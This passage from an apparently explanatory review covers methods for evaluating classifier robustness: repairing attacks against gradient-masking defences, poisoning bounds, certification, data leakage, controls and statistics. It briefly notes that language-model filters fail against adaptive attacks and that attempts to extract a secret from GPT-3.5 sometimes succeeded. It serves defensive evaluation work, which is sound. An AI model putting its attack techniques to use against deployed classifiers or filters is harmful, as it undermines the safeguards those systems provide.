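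| JPEG compression | Attack left out the compression | 74% | 1% |
| Deep Neural Rejection | Too few steps, search stuck | 75% | 3% |

Defensive distillation trains a network to be so confident that the gradient of its loss rounds to zero, which makes a gradient-based attack fail. Pintor and colleagues fixed the attack by computing the loss from the class scores, before the network converts them into probabilities.

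JPEG compression causes a similar problem because it rounds numbers, and rounding has no useful derivative. The designers of that defence had attacked the network without the compression and hoped that the altered images would also fool the full system. The repaired attack compresses the image when it runs the classifier, but ignores the compression when it computes the gradient. This method, called backward pass differentiable approximation, usually works because a compressed image looks much like the original, so the gradient is still roughly right.

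A defence that randomly transforms each image before classifying it gives a different gradient every time, so a single gradient can mislead the search. Suppose that raising one colour value increases the loss with an average slope of 1, but single measurements of the slope have a standard deviation of 10. One measurement then has the right sign only 54% of the time. The average of 400 measurements has a standard deviation of 0.5 and has the right sign about 98% of the time. An attack on a randomised classifier should therefore average over many random draws at each step. Averaging over slightly altered copies of the image also helped against k-Winners-Take-All, a defence whose loss jumps up and down as the image changes.

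The number of attack steps alone can decide the result. The designers of the ensemble defence had used 10 steps. When Pintor and colleagues used 100, robust accuracy fell from 48% to 0%.

A loss that works well against one defence can fail against another, as AutoAttack's cross-entropy and ratio attacks show. Against defensive distillation, the cross-entropy attack left 99% of images correctly classified and the ratio attack left none. Against the detector in the fifth row, the cross-entropy attack left 3% and the ratio attack left 68%. An evaluator who ran only one of these attacks would have greatly overestimated the robustness of one of the defences.

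Some faults are in the software. An attack may find an image at step 40 that fools the classifier, then cross back over the boundary and return one at step 50 that does not. In 2021, Pintor and colleagues found that the projected gradient descent code in four widely used libraries returned the last image instead of the best one. In the original test of k-Winners-Take-All, the attack had found and then lost a working alteration for 23% of the images.

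### Attacks designed for the defence

The failures in the table were already known when Pintor and colleagues studied them, because other researchers had broken most of these defences. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven appeared robust because their gradients were useless to an attacker. New attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partly.

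Two years later, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, examined thirteen newer defences and broke them all. Guidelines for testing defences had appeared in 2019, and the designers had tried to use adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the particular defence, but their attacks were too weak. These counts don't estimate the share of today's defences that would fail, but they show that experienced researchers often overestimated the robustness of their own work.

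Deep Neural Rejection is an example of a defence that requires an adapted attack. It adds an extra class for suspicious images. An attack that only pushes an image away from its true class may push it into this rejection class, where the attacker gains nothing. The adapted attack avoids the rejection class while searching for a wrong answer that the system will accept.

Fixed collections of known attacks have similarly overstated the robustness of filters on language models, which often fail once attackers adapt to them.

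### Signs that the search has failed

An evaluator can detect many of these faults without knowing the true worst case. The first six rows below correspond to the six indicators that Pintor and colleagues propose, and the other rows follow from what each attacker is allowed to do.

| What the evaluator sees | Likely fault | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error | Part of the classifier has no usable gradient | Approximate that part |
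| The loss jumps when the input barely changes | Randomness or an erratic loss | Average over many draws |
| The search found a working alteration but returned a failed one | Faulty code | Keep the best result |
| The loss is still improving at the last steps | Search stopped too early | More steps or a different step size |
| The input fools a copy of the classifier but not the full system | Attack leaves out part of the defence | Attack the whole system |
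| The attack fails even with an unlimited budget | Search is stuck | Change the loss or the starting point |
| Success falls as the budget grows | Search gets worse in the larger space | Reuse results from smaller budgets |
| An attacker with only queries does better than one with full access | Gradients are misleading | Repair the gradient attack and combine the results |
| More restarts still lower robust accuracy | Too few starting points | Keep adding restarts |

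The unlimited-budget test works because an attacker with no limit can replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a lorry. Unless the classifier gives every input the same label, some input will get a different one, so the attack's success rate must approach 100%. The success rate also cannot fall as the budget grows, because every change allowed at 4/255 is also allowed at 8/255.

The same reasoning applies to poisoning. An attacker who is allowed to mislabel up to 20% of the training data can choose to mislabel only 10%. Khan and Abusaqer tested a linear SVM that lost slightly less accuracy with 20% wrong labels than with 10%, so their 20% attack could not have been the strongest possible within that limit.

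An attacker with full access can always ignore the gradient and use queries alone, so full access can't make the best attack weaker. RobustBench flags an evaluation if Square, AutoAttack's query-only attack, yields a lower robust accuracy than the gradient-based attacks. Pintor and colleagues point out that this check can miss faults, because searching without gradients is harder and takes more computation.

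Some of the signs need a numerical threshold. To test for an erratic loss, Pintor and colleagues sample 100 points within a distance of 0.001 of the image and calculate how much the loss at each point differs from the loss at the image. They treat an average difference of 10% or more as a warning. To test whether the search stopped too early, they record the best loss found so far at every step. If the last 10 steps account for at least 1% of the total improvement, the search should run for more steps.

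They also recommend an order for the checks. The evaluator first tests the gradient and the stability of the loss on a few images, since running the full attack is pointless if either is faulty. After the full run, the evaluator looks for lost successes, unfinished searches and failed transfers. The evaluator then fixes these problems and repeats the attack on the affected images. If the attack still fails, the evaluator tries it with an unlimited budget on a small sample.

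As controls, Pintor and colleagues tested an undefended network and an adversarially trained one. Robust accuracy was 0% for the first and 48% for the second, and none of the indicators gave a warning. They stress that the absence of warnings does not prove that the attack was the strongest possible. A search can get stuck on a poor result however many steps it takes, so a stable result is necessary but not sufficient to show that the attack was strong enough.

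### How much attacks and their implementations differ

Even a sound attack may find larger changes to an input than it needs to fool the classifier. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 20 gradient-based attacks, in 102 implementations, on five CIFAR-10 models and four ImageNet models. It allowed each attack up to 2,000 passes through the model per image, counting both forward passes, which compute an answer, and backward passes, which compute a gradient. It limited passes rather than steps because some attacks use several passes in one step.

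For each image, Cinà and colleagues took the smallest successful change that any attack had found. These changes define an empirical best attack, and its security evaluation curve is the reference for all the others. The optimality of attack *a* is

(*ρ* × *ε*₀ − *A*_a) / (*ρ* × *ε*₀ − *A*_best),

where *ρ* is clean accuracy, *ε*₀ is the budget at which the best attack reduces accuracy to zero, and *A* is the area under an attack's curve up to *ε*₀. An attack that matches the best one everywhere scores 100%, and one that finds nothing scores 0%.

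For example, suppose a classifier gets four images right, and the smallest known changes that fool it are 2, 4, 6 and 8 steps. The area under the best curve is the average of these distances, 5. Another attack needs 3, 4 and 8 steps for the first three images and fails on the fourth, which counts as 8 steps. Its area is 5.75, so its optimality is (8 − 5.75)/(8 − 5) = 75%.

No attack averaged 100% across the models on either data set, which supports combining several attacks. The results for APGD, the improved version of projected gradient descent that AutoAttack uses, depended heavily on who had written the code.

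| Data and type of budget | Stronger implementation | Weaker implementation | Difference in the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ₁ | 90.9% (original code) | 26% (ART library) | One random start or five |
| ImageNet, ℓ₂ | 95.9% (AdvLib library) | 36.2% (original code) | Ratio loss or cross-entropy |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 97% (AdvLib library) | 39.1% (original code) | Ratio loss or cross-entropy |

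The ℓ₁ budget in the first row limits the sum of the sizes of all changes. More random starts usually make an attack stronger, but here they used up the permitted passes before the attack could try smaller budgets. The inventors' original code was stronger in one comparison and weaker in the other two, so using it does not guarantee a strong attack either. A report should list the library and its version, the loss, and the number of steps and restarts. On the basis of these results, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) advise practitioners in *Evaluating the Evaluators* to check an implementation before relying on it.

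The optimality score covers the whole curve, so an attack that scores 26% may misstate robust accuracy at one budget by much less or much more than 74 points. The score also compares attacks only with one another, so all of them could miss the same small change.

Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, built combinations of attacks and compared them with AutoAttack on 30 models. They used 17 of the models to decide how to divide a fixed number of passes among the attacks. At each stage, their method added the run that gave the largest gain in average optimality per extra pass. They tested the combinations on the other 13 models, using 1,000 images for each model and type of budget.

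The next table shows the results on those 13 models with 12,000 passes per image, at the budgets AutoAttack normally uses. A positive difference means the new combination gave a lower robust accuracy, and so was the stronger attack.

| Type of budget | Models on which the combination matched or beat AutoAttack | Average difference |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ₁ | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points |
| ℓ₂ | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points |
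| ℓ∞ | 5 of 13 | −0.2 points |

AutoAttack was therefore slightly stronger than the new combinations for the ℓ∞ budget, the most common in this research. Its largest error on these models came with an ℓ₂ budget on ImageNet, where one model had 20.3% robust accuracy under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the new combination. Over whole curves, the new combinations did better for all three types of budget. That comparison favours them somewhat, because Scionis and colleagues measured optimality against the best results from the same pool of attacks they had used to build the combinations.

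Rankings also depended on the budget. On CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 models moved by at least five places as the ℓ₂ budget varied.

Pintor and colleagues had applied the unlimited-budget test to six other defences, most of them from RobustBench, and it gave a warning for all six. Under AutoAttack's gradient attacks, one of these defences, by Stutz and colleagues, had 90% robust accuracy, and another, by Rebuffi and colleagues, had about 64%. At the same budget of 8/255, Scionis and colleagues later measured 0% for a model by Stutz and colleagues and 61.9% for one by Rebuffi and colleagues. The two papers may have used different versions or different rules for counting rejected images. Still, the comparison suggests that the warning can accompany either a huge error or a small one, so the evaluator has to repair the attack to find out how large the error is.

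Scionis and colleagues propose a way to save computation when comparing a new defence with an established one. More passes can only lower a measured curve, so if the new defence's curve after 4,000 passes is already below the established defence's curve after 12,000, they reject the new defence without further tests. This is a sensible screening rule, but the established defence's curve is also only an upper bound, and a stronger attack might lower it further.

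All the attacks in this pool need gradients. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that the pool cannot properly test defences that hide their gradients or include non-differentiable steps, so an evaluator would still need the checks for misleading gradients.

### Certificates by voting

Randomised smoothing provides certificates against evasion. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) developed the standard version in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. The system makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, classifies them all, and returns the most common answer. If the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation *σ*, and the top class wins a share *p* of all possible noisy copies, no change with an ℓ₂ length below

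*R* = *σ* × Φ⁻¹(*p*)

can alter the answer. Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the number of standard deviations below which a share *p* of a normal distribution lies. With *σ* = 0.25 and *p* = 97.7%, it is 2, so *R* is 0.5.

Altering the image by 0.5 moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by two standard deviations. The proof assumes the arrangement of errors that would help the attacker most, with the 2.3% of copies that get a different answer all at the far edge of the cloud, in the direction of the move. The move then raises the share of different answers to 50%, and any smaller move leaves the original answer in the majority.

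The system can't classify every possible noisy copy, so it estimates *p* from a sample and uses a cautious lower limit. If 1,000 copies all get the same label, *p* is at least 99.3%, with 99.9% confidence. With *σ* = 0.25, that certifies a radius of about 0.62, even though the vote was unanimous. Stronger noise can increase the radius but makes the images harder to classify.

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) certifies robustness to poisoning by dividing the training data into separate groups, training one classifier on each, and letting the classifiers vote. A fixed rule assigns each training example to a group based only on that example's content, so adding one poisoned example can affect only one classifier.

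Suppose an engineer trains 51 spam filters this way, and 34 label a message spam while 17 label it legitimate. Eight poisoned emails can change at most eight votes, which leaves 26 to 25 in favour of spam. A ninth could reverse the result. The certificate for this message therefore covers up to eight added emails, whatever they contain. Altering an existing email can change two votes, because the old version leaves one group and the new version may enter another.

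The drawback of this guarantee is that each filter trains on only one fifty-first of the data. Using more groups can increase the number of poisoned emails the vote withstands, but it leaves each filter with less training data.

Both certificates apply only to the voting system as a whole, not to a single classifier trained in the ordinary way. They also don't cover attacks outside the stated budget. For example, a smoothing certificate for small pixel changes doesn't cover a rotated image or poisoned training data.

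### The gap between certified and attacked accuracy

For CIFAR-10 with an ℓ₂ budget of 0.5, the leading model on RobustBench as of July 2026 has 87.28% accuracy under attack. *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) reported certified accuracy of just over 70% at the same budget, about 17 points lower. Both figures date from 2024.

These are two different classifiers, so the gap between them doesn't measure the uncertainty about either one. The model that scored 87.28% might do much worse against a better attack, and the certified classifier might withstand much stronger attacks than its proof covers. To bound one system's degradation, an evaluator has to both attack and certify that system.

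A certificate for an ℓ₂ budget of 0.5 is of little use against the standard ℓ∞ budget for this data set, which allows changes whose ℓ₂ norm is more than three times as large.

The gap between proven robustness and successful attacks is even larger for poisoning. Levine and Feizi could certify at least half of the CIFAR-10 test images against nine added training images. In the benchmark by Schwarzschild and colleagues, attackers could add 500 images, and most of their attacks on networks trained from scratch still failed. For a wide range of budgets, the proof gives no guarantee and the known attacks may be too weak.

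### A detector for which the attacker's effort can be calculated

If a classifier is simple enough, it can be analysed mathematically instead of searching for a better attack. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, calculated how much poisoned data an attacker needs to defeat a detector that learns from normal traffic. The detector computes the centre of its training points and raises an alarm for any new point further than a radius *r* from that centre. It updates the centre as traffic arrives, so an attacker can shift the centre towards an intrusion until the detector accepts the intrusion.

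The attacker knows the detector's current state but can only add points. The best poisoned point lies on the line from the centre to the intrusion, at the edge of the accepted region, because a point further out would set off an alarm and one further in would move the centre less. Kloft and Laskov measure the attacker's progress as *D*, the distance the centre has moved divided by *r*.

If the detector started with *n* points and remembers everything, each new point has less influence than the last. After *i* poisoned points,

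*D* ≤ ln(1 + *i*/*n*), so the attacker needs *i* ≥ *n* × (e^*D* − 1).

If the detector instead keeps the weight of new points constant, as it must to follow changes in normal traffic, then *D* = *i*/*n*. With *n* = 1,000, an attacker then needs at least 2,000 poisoned points to move the centre by two radii and at least 5,000 to move it by five. Without constant weight, the attacker needs at least 6,389 and 147,413 points respectively.

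Those figures assume that the attacker controls all new traffic. Normal traffic pulls the centre back, and the further the centre has moved, the harder it pulls. If the attacker supplies a share *ν* of the traffic, the average push per point is *ν*/*n* and the average pull is (1 − *ν*) × *D*/*n*. The two are equal when

*D* = *ν* / (1 − *ν*).

On average, the centre can move only a limited distance, however long the attack lasts. For an attacker with 5% of the traffic, that limit is about 0.053 radii.

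The formula assumes that the detector keeps learning from all normal traffic. In practice, some normal requests will fall outside the accepted region as the centre moves, and the detector will stop learning from them, which weakens the pull. Kloft and Laskov therefore also analyse a detector that stops updating when its false positive rate exceeds a limit *α*. The bound then becomes

*D* ≤ (*ν* + *α* × (1 − *ν*)) / ((1 − *ν*) × (1 − *α*)).

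With *α* = 0.5% and *ν* = 15.2%, the limit rises only from 0.179 to 0.185 radii.

The prediction was tested on recorded web requests and 20 kinds of intrusion. One intrusion, which exploited a fault in a Microsoft web server, lay 0.179 radii outside the accepted region. Solving the simpler formula for *ν*, the share of traffic the attacker must supply, gives 0.179 / 1.179, or 15.2%. In the simulation, the attack failed when the attacker supplied 14% and succeeded at 16%. The predicted shares for all 20 kinds ranged from 5.5% to 15.2%.

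The calculation applies to this detector and this way of updating it, and it assumes that normal traffic stays centred where it began. An attacker who can disguise the intrusion so that it starts closer to the accepted region needs a smaller share. The share is harder to reach on busier sites. For the intrusion at 0.179 radii, the attacker has to send more than 179 poisoned requests for every 1,000 ordinary ones, which is easy on a site with 1,000 visits a day and hard on one with 100 million.

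## Data splits, controls and sample sizes

An evaluator with a strong attack still has to show that the attack caused the drop in performance. A classifier can also do worse because the test data are newer than the training data, because a faulty tool damaged the test files, or by chance. If the clean score is too high, the drop looks larger than it is.

### How often test data leak into training

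Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, checked 30 papers from the four leading security conferences for ten common faults. Every paper had at least three. In 90%, at least part of the work used data that did not properly represent the security problem. In 73%, the model learned at least partly from information that would not be available in practice, a fault called data snooping. The 30 papers were chosen as examples, not at random, so these percentages are only a rough guide to the field. When the team surveyed the papers' authors, all 49 who replied agreed that their own paper might have at least one of the faults.

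Arp and colleagues distinguish three kinds of data snooping:

- Test snooping means using the test set before the final evaluation, for example to choose features or settings.
- Temporal snooping means ignoring the order in time, so that a model trains on data from after the inputs it has to classify.
- Selective snooping means cleaning the data with knowledge that nobody would have in use, such as removing outliers identified from the training and test data together.

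Some of these mistakes are easy to miss. For example, many text classifiers give more weight to words that are rare in the collection. If engineers calculate these weights before splitting the collection, the test emails have already influenced the classifier.

### Time order

*TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024) measured how temporal snooping affects the F₁ scores of two malware detectors, using 259,230 Android apps from 2014 to 2018, about 10% of them malware. Drebin is a linear SVM that uses features such as the permissions an app requests, and DeepDrebin is a neural network that uses the same features. F₁ is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of malware caught).

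| Test | Drebin | DeepDrebin |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-fold cross-validation on all years | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Training on 2014, testing on 2015–2018 | 0.47 | 0.36 |

Malware comes in families of close variants. Cross-validation puts some members of almost every family in the training set, whereas a detector in use must also classify malware from families that did not exist when it was trained. The second row is a harsh test, because most operators would retrain a detector at some point in four years. Still, an evaluator who attacked the cross-validated Drebin would start the security evaluation curve at 0.85, which the detector would be unlikely to reach in use.

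Kan and colleagues propose three rules for splitting the data. Every training sample must be older than every test sample. The legitimate and malicious samples in each test period must come from the same time window, or the classifier may learn to tell old apps from new ones. The test set must also contain a realistic share of malware.

The third rule matters because precision depends on the share of malicious apps in the test set. Suppose a detector catches 80% of malware and wrongly flags 2% of legitimate apps. Among 1,000 apps with 100 malicious ones, it raises 80 correct alarms and 18 false ones, so its precision is 82% and its F₁ is 0.81. With 900 malicious apps, the same detector raises 720 correct alarms and 2 false ones, and its F₁ rises to 0.89. False negative and false positive rates do not depend on this share.

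### Splits that follow the rules and still mislead

*Beyond the TESSERACT* (Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) compared two collections of Android apps that both follow the three rules. Five detectors all scored higher on one collection than on the other, even for the same years.

One possible cause is where the apps come from. In a separate experiment, the researchers took legitimate apps from one group of app stores and malware from another. Drebin's F₁ was 0.899 when the test apps came from the same sources as the training apps. It fell to 0.082 when they swapped the sources in the test set, because the detector had mostly learned to recognise the store. Arp and colleagues had found a milder version of the problem, in which a link to Google Play was one of the five features that most strongly marked an app as harmless.

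Results also depend on the year of the split. On one of the collections, Chow and colleagues trained each detector on one year and tested it on the next. Drebin's average scores for the four pairs of years were 0.71, 0.75, 0.63 and 0.80. MalScan, a detector based on the structure of an app's code, averaged 0.45, 0.42, 0.53 and 0.83. A researcher who had only the last pair would have preferred MalScan. Chow and colleagues recommend reporting the mean and standard deviation over several splits, which gives 0.72 ± 0.06 for Drebin and 0.56 ± 0.16 for MalScan. They also warn against ordering apps by the date stored in the program file, since attackers can easily change it.

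In one survey, 95% of the Android malware datasets broke at least three of the survey's own recommendations. Some of those recommendations are new, so earlier researchers could not have followed them. The situation for Windows malware looks similar. *EXE-Bench* (2026) finds that evaluations still differ in their splits, thresholds and tuning, and that most ignore changes over time.

*Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (2026) sets out a more careful protocol. It trains only on files that predate the test files and sets the threshold using the last weeks of the training period. It also runs the same procedure on one random split of the same files to show how much ignoring time would have inflated the result.

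Language models make leakage harder to rule out, because their developers often don't disclose the training data. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 72 papers on language models and security from 2023 and 2024 and found leakage present or likely in 65% of them. In its experiment on detecting vulnerable code, adding 20% of the test data to the fine-tuning data raised F₁ by about 0.08 to 0.11. An evaluator can reduce the risk by testing on material that appeared after the model's training ended.

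### Data for the attacker and settings for the defender

An attacker often prepares something in advance, such as poisoned training data, a substitute classifier, or a list of words to add to every spam message. The evaluator should build it from data outside the test set. A word list made from the test emails can exploit chance features of those emails, and it will probably work less well on the spammer's next campaign.

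Projected gradient descent is different because it alters one input at a time. The evaluator can run it on the test input itself and keep the best of many attempts, since a white-box attacker could do the same. A targeted poisoning attack also has to be designed around its specific target. But the evaluator must not choose the attack's general settings on the test targets and then report the success rate on those targets as if the settings had been chosen on other data.

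For a spam filter, the engineers might train on mail from January to June and set the threshold on mail from July. The simulated attacker collects mail from another server up to the end of July, and the evaluator scores the attack on mail from August and September. Messages from the same spam campaign should not appear on both sides of a split.

With poisoning, the result can also depend on whether the engineers choose the training settings before or after the attack. In the intrusion-detection experiment by Biggio and colleagues, engineers who tune before the poisoning would pick *γ* = 0.5, which did better on clean data but worse under attack. Engineers who tune afterwards on traffic they know to be clean could pick *γ* = 0.01. If they tune on traffic that also contains poison, they might pick either.

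Keeping the settings from the clean run isolates the effect of the poison. Tuning them again shows what would happen to a system that retunes itself, provided the evaluator uses tuning data that the system's operators would have. Both experiments are legitimate, but the evaluator has to report which one they ran.

### Controls

Each control tests a different explanation for the drop.

| Control | Explanation it can rule out |
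|---|---|
| The same inputs without the attack | The classifier already made these errors |
| The same file processing with no malicious change | The tool that rebuilds the files caused the errors |
| Random changes of the same size | Any change of this size would have worked |
| Random label flips at the same share | Ordinary labelling mistakes would do as much harm |
| Later data without the simulated attack | The passage of time caused the drop |

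The random changes in the control must be the same size as the attacker's. If the attacker may move every colour value by up to 8/255, the control should move every value by the full 8/255 and choose only the direction at random. Milder noise would exaggerate how much the attacker gains by choosing changes deliberately. For a spammer who changes ten words, the control adds or obfuscates ten random words.

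If random changes work almost as well as the attack and both success rates are high, the classifier is fragile even without a skilled opponent. Low rates for both may mean that the search for a good attack failed.

Random label flips serve as the same kind of control for poisoning. Mislabelled images barely affected the ResNet-18 that Lu and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, so nearly all the damage from their optimised poison came from its design. The random flips should also go in the same direction as the attacker's. An attacker who only relabels malware as legitimate makes the classifier more likely to classify software as legitimate, and random flips in both directions would not reproduce that effect.

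To separate the effect of an attack from that of drift, the evaluator needs scores on the later data both with and without the attack. Suppose a filter misses 3% of spam in January and 12% in June, and a simulated attack on the June spam raises the figure to 40%. Of the 37-point increase since January, 28 points are due to the attack and 9 to drift. An evaluator who compared only the attacked June spam with the January score would attribute all 37 points to the attack. Calling this drift "natural" is slightly misleading, because some of the June spammers will also have been trying to get past filters.

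The classifier must also stay the same between the two measurements, but a company that provides it over the internet may change it. Evertz and colleagues ran one method for detecting hateful posts on several versions of GPT-4. A version from 2023 caught 82% of the hateful posts, and one from early 2024 caught 41%. An evaluator who measured the clean score on the first version and the attacked score on the second could report a degradation of 41 percentage points even if the attack had no effect.

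An attack's success rate also varies between model versions. The researchers' attempts to make GPT-3.5 Turbo reveal a secret succeeded 4.6% of the time on one version and 16.1% on another. These models are old, but recording the version still matters. Of the 72 papers in the review, 53 did not identify their models precisely enough for anyone to repeat the work.

### Whether the altered input still works

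A simulated attack can give a classifier a combination of features that no real object could have. For example, a detector of botnets (networks of hijacked computers) might use the total number of bytes in a connection, the number of packets, and the average number of bytes per packet. A feature-level attack can lower the average without changing the other two, which is impossible in a real connection. Problem-space attacks instead change the traffic, file or text itself, and the detector then computes the features from the changed version.

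In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) tested whether training classifiers to resist unrealistic attacks, which take less computation, also protects them against realistic ones. They used seven datasets of text, botnet traffic and Windows malware. The realistic botnet attack still altered features directly, but it preserved the relations between them.

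For botnets, training on unrealistic examples protected the classifier well. For text it helped only a little, and for malware it did not help, however many examples the researchers used. They explain the difference by comparing how the attacks move an input through the classifier's feature space. For malware, the unrealistic attack moved files a much shorter distance than the realistic one did, and in different directions.

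The study undermines the common assumption that an attacker who can set features freely must be stronger than one who has to modify real programs. A change to a real program may alter many features at once and far exceed the feature-level attack's budget, so a detector that passes the feature-level test could fail against real files. Because the study concerns training, it doesn't directly show how far a feature-level test misjudges robustness.

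Realistic attacks are slow, which explains why researchers avoid them. In the malware experiment, the unrealistic attack took 0.002 seconds per example and the realistic one took 45.3 seconds. In one day, a single process could make about 43 million unrealistic examples or 1,900 realistic ones. A reasonable compromise is to run the fast attack on the whole test set and the realistic attack on a random sample of it.

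A real file can also be useless to the attacker if the alteration has broken its malicious code. In *DroidBreaker*, Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026) reviewed ten earlier attacks on Android malware detectors. Most of the evaluations checked little more than whether the altered app could be installed and started. Malicious code often runs in the background, so an app can open normally even when that code is broken. Scano and colleagues instead ran the original and altered apps and compared their logs and their calls to Android's programming interface. They found that the weaker checks had overestimated success rates.

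Suppose an evaluator uses a tool to alter 100 malicious apps. The tool rebuilds 70 of them, 63 of those get past the detector, and 42 of those still do what the malware was written to do. The success rate is 42 out of 100, or 42%. An evaluator who ignores the failed builds and never checks whether the apps still work would report 63 out of 70, or 90%.

An app may break only because the tool that altered it was crude, and a better tool might have kept it working. Scano and colleagues built a tool whose altered apps kept their behaviour and roughly halved the number of detections by the commercial scanners on VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus programs. Checking whether altered apps still work therefore corrects the success rate of one attack, but doesn't show that the detector is safe.

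For text, the usual check is human judgement. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) proposes asking people to rate, from 1 to 5, whether an altered sentence preserves the original's meaning. Asking whether the sentences are "similar" works badly because people may call "the film was good" and "the film was not good" similar. *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2022) uses human judgements to estimate a "real" success rate, which counts only the altered sentences that kept their meaning.

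This requirement is hard even for people to meet. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), people replaced words in reviews to fool a sentiment classifier. Their success rate dropped to 49% once they had to keep the sentiment and make the text sound natural. For spam, the judges should decide whether the altered message still makes the spammer's offer clear enough for someone to respond.

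### How precise a score is

Even a perfect attack gives a slightly different score on a different sample of test inputs. If robust accuracy on *n* independent inputs is *p*, the approximate 95% interval is

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*).

If a classifier's measured accuracy under attack is 60% on 1,000 inputs, the 95% confidence interval is 60% ± 3.0 points. The margin is 9.6 points with 100 inputs and about 1 point with 10,000. The interval covers only the random error from sampling the inputs. It does not account for a stronger attack, which could reduce accuracy to far below the interval's lower end.

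The degradation has its own confidence interval. Suppose that, on the same 1,000 inputs, accuracy is 90% without the attack and 60% with it. The attacker can always leave an input unchanged, so the attack turned no wrong answers into correct ones, and it turned 300 correct answers into wrong ones. The degradation is therefore a proportion of the inputs, 30%, with a margin of error of 2.8 points.

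When an evaluator compares two classifiers, it helps to test them on the same inputs under the same attack procedure. Suppose that, on 1,000 inputs, classifier A alone withstands the attack on 80 and classifier B alone withstands it on 60. On the other 860, both succeed or both fail, so those inputs do not favour either one. A leads by 2 points. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired results, gives

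*z* = (80 − 60) / √(80 + 60) ≈ 1.7.

That is below 1.96, the usual threshold for significance at the 5% level. If the two classifiers were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear about 9% of the time. If the evaluator had used two separate samples of 1,000 inputs and found 62% and 60%, *z* would be only about 0.9, because differences in the difficulty of the inputs would add noise. With 10,000 shared inputs and the same proportions, *z* would be 5.3.

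### When no attempt succeeds

If 200 independent targeted attempts all fail, the success rate *p* could still be as high as about 1.5% at the 95% confidence level, found by solving (1 − *p*)²⁰⁰ = 0.05. At that rate, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 78% chance of succeeding at least once.

This holds only if the attempts are independent. If the evaluator chose 20 targets and tried each one ten times, the ten tries on each target may well have the same outcome. In the worst case there are only 20 independent results, and the upper limit is about 14%.

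### Repeating the training for poisoning attacks

For a poisoning attack, the unit of repetition is the training run. Testing one poisoned classifier on 10,000 inputs gives a precise estimate for that classifier, but another run with different starting weights or a different draw of poisoned examples may produce a better or worse one.

Suppose five poisoned classifiers lose 2, 5, 3, 9 and 1 points of accuracy compared with five clean ones. The mean loss is 4 points and the standard deviation is about 3.2. With only five runs, the 95% interval is 4 ± 3.9 points, so the true average loss could be from almost nothing to about 8 points. If the evaluator pooled the 50,000 test answers and treated them as independent, the margin would shrink to about 0.4 points, which is far too small.

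Each poisoned run should be paired with a clean run that matches its starting weights, clean data and training order as closely as possible. Experiments on targeted poisoning also need multiple targets as well as repeated runs. Xu and colleagues ran eight trials for each attack, which show how much the result varies for one picture, but an estimate for other pictures is based on only the 100 they used.

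### What Article 15 of the EU AI Act asks

Cinà and colleagues note that the reliability of these tests matters more now that the European Union's AI Act sets robustness and cybersecurity requirements for high-risk AI systems. Article 15 requires these systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and keep it throughout their life. The provider must state the system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. The system must also resist attempts by outsiders to exploit its weaknesses. Where appropriate, it must have measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoned data, tampered pre-trained components, and inputs designed to cause mistakes.

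Article 15 sets no minimum robust accuracy and prescribes no particular attack, so a provider still has to justify the choice of test. The high-risk duties do not yet apply as of October 2026. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026), an amending law moved them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date is for systems in the areas the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and the later one for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. An ordinary spam filter would probably not count as high-risk.

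### What a report must state

A reader needs the following details to interpret a degradation figure or repeat the experiment:

- the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability, and the budget, including what any percentage of poison is a percentage of;
- the source and dates of the data, the rule for labelling them, and the share of malicious inputs in the training and test sets;
- the exact version of the classifier and any defence, with the date of access for an online service;
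- the split, the data available to the attacker, and the data used to choose settings and thresholds;
- whether the engineers tuned before or after the poisoning, and on which data;
- the attack's code library and version, loss, steps, restarts and number of queries, with the results of the checks for a failed search;
- clean and attacked scores on the same inputs, with false negatives and false positives separate;
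- the result of each control;
- the number of inputs the evaluator tried to alter, the number that fooled the classifier, and the number of those that still worked, with the method of checking;
- the number of inputs, targets, time splits and training runs, and an interval based on the right one of these.

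## Comparing degradation across attack types

A company that can afford only one defence may want to know whether its classifier is more vulnerable to poisoning or to evasion, but the answer depends on the attack budgets the evaluator chooses. Suppose an image classifier loses 14 points of accuracy when an attacker poisons 3% of its training data. It loses 40 points when an attacker may change every colour value by up to 8/255, but only 10 points when the limit is 2/255. Pixel changes, poisoned samples and queries are different units, so there is no reason to match 3% poison with 8/255 rather than with 2/255.

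The two losses also apply to different inputs. The 40-point loss from evasion assumes that someone attacks every image, while the 14-point loss from poisoning occurs on unaltered images. If attackers send 5% of the images, evasion lowers accuracy over all traffic by 2 points and poisoning still lowers it by 14. An evaluator therefore needs to put both the budgets and the outcomes on comparable scales before concluding that a classifier is more vulnerable to poisoning than to evasion.

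### Comparisons within one unit

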